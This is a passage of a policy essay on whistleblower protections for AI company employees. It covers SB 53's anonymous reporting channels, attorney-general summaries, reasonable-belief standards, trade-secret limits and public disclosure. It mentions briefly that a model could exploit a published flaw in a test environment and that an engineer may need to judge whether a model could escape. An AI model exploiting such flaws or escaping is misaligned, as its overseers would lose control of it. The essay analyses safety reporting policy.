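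The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, scored them out of ten on whether they say publicly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. Anthropic received 10, and OpenAI and Google 7 each. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) received 0. These five companies have published no such assurance, but the score does not show that they have silenced anyone.

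The California Legislature set a minimum standard for these channels. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share reports at least quarterly with directors and officers, excluding any who are accused. The monthly updates sensibly address the common fear that nobody will act on a report. Anonymity may be less useful in practice, because a manager can guess who reported a hole in a test environment if only three people know about it.

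Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summaries will provide the first regular figures on how often AI employees use such a law, though a low number could mean either that companies are careful or that employees are afraid to report.

### False alarms and dangerous secrets

A law that protects warnings about legal work will also protect some mistaken warnings. Legislators usually deal with this through a reasonable-belief standard, under which an employee needs good grounds for her concern but does not have to be right. Under SB 53, an employee can use her company's anonymous internal channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but needs "reasonable cause" to go to the attorney general. Colleagues who understand the system can therefore clear up many misunderstandings before an official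 hears of them. A false alarm also does limited harm, because a report under SB 53 does not stop any research by itself.

Companies have a stronger complaint about trade secrets, since a warning about a model may reveal how it works. SB 53 and the federal bill protect employees who take such information to public authorities, but not those who give it to a newspaper. California also exempts employees' reports from its public records law. Before passing a report to another part of government, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. These rules also reduce the chance that someone will learn from a report how to misuse a dangerous model or pathogen.

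An employee who reports confidentially depends on the official who receives her report. If he does nothing, the public will not learn of the danger unless she risks her job by revealing it. Neither American law gives her the freedom to warn the public, which Kokotajlo wanted, and SB 53 does not mention former employees. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The EU directive contains a similar exception. But an imminent danger may be unsafe to describe. An engineer who published a weakness in a test environment before anyone had fixed it could help an attacker, or the model itself, exploit it. She could reasonably say in public that she had reported a serious danger and that nobody had acted, and keep the technical details for officials.

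Independent advice would help an employee judge what she can safely say. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the signatories of the 2024 letter for free, and AIWI puts AI employees in touch with lawyers who will also represent them for free. A lawyer can explain whether a worry is likely to meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but she may need another engineer to help her judge whether a model is likely to escape. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside technical experts among the people she may tell. Legislators could let employees consult a small panel of experts who are bound to secrecy. This would especially help employees who are unsure whether they are right, and it could stop some false alarms before they reach a regulator.
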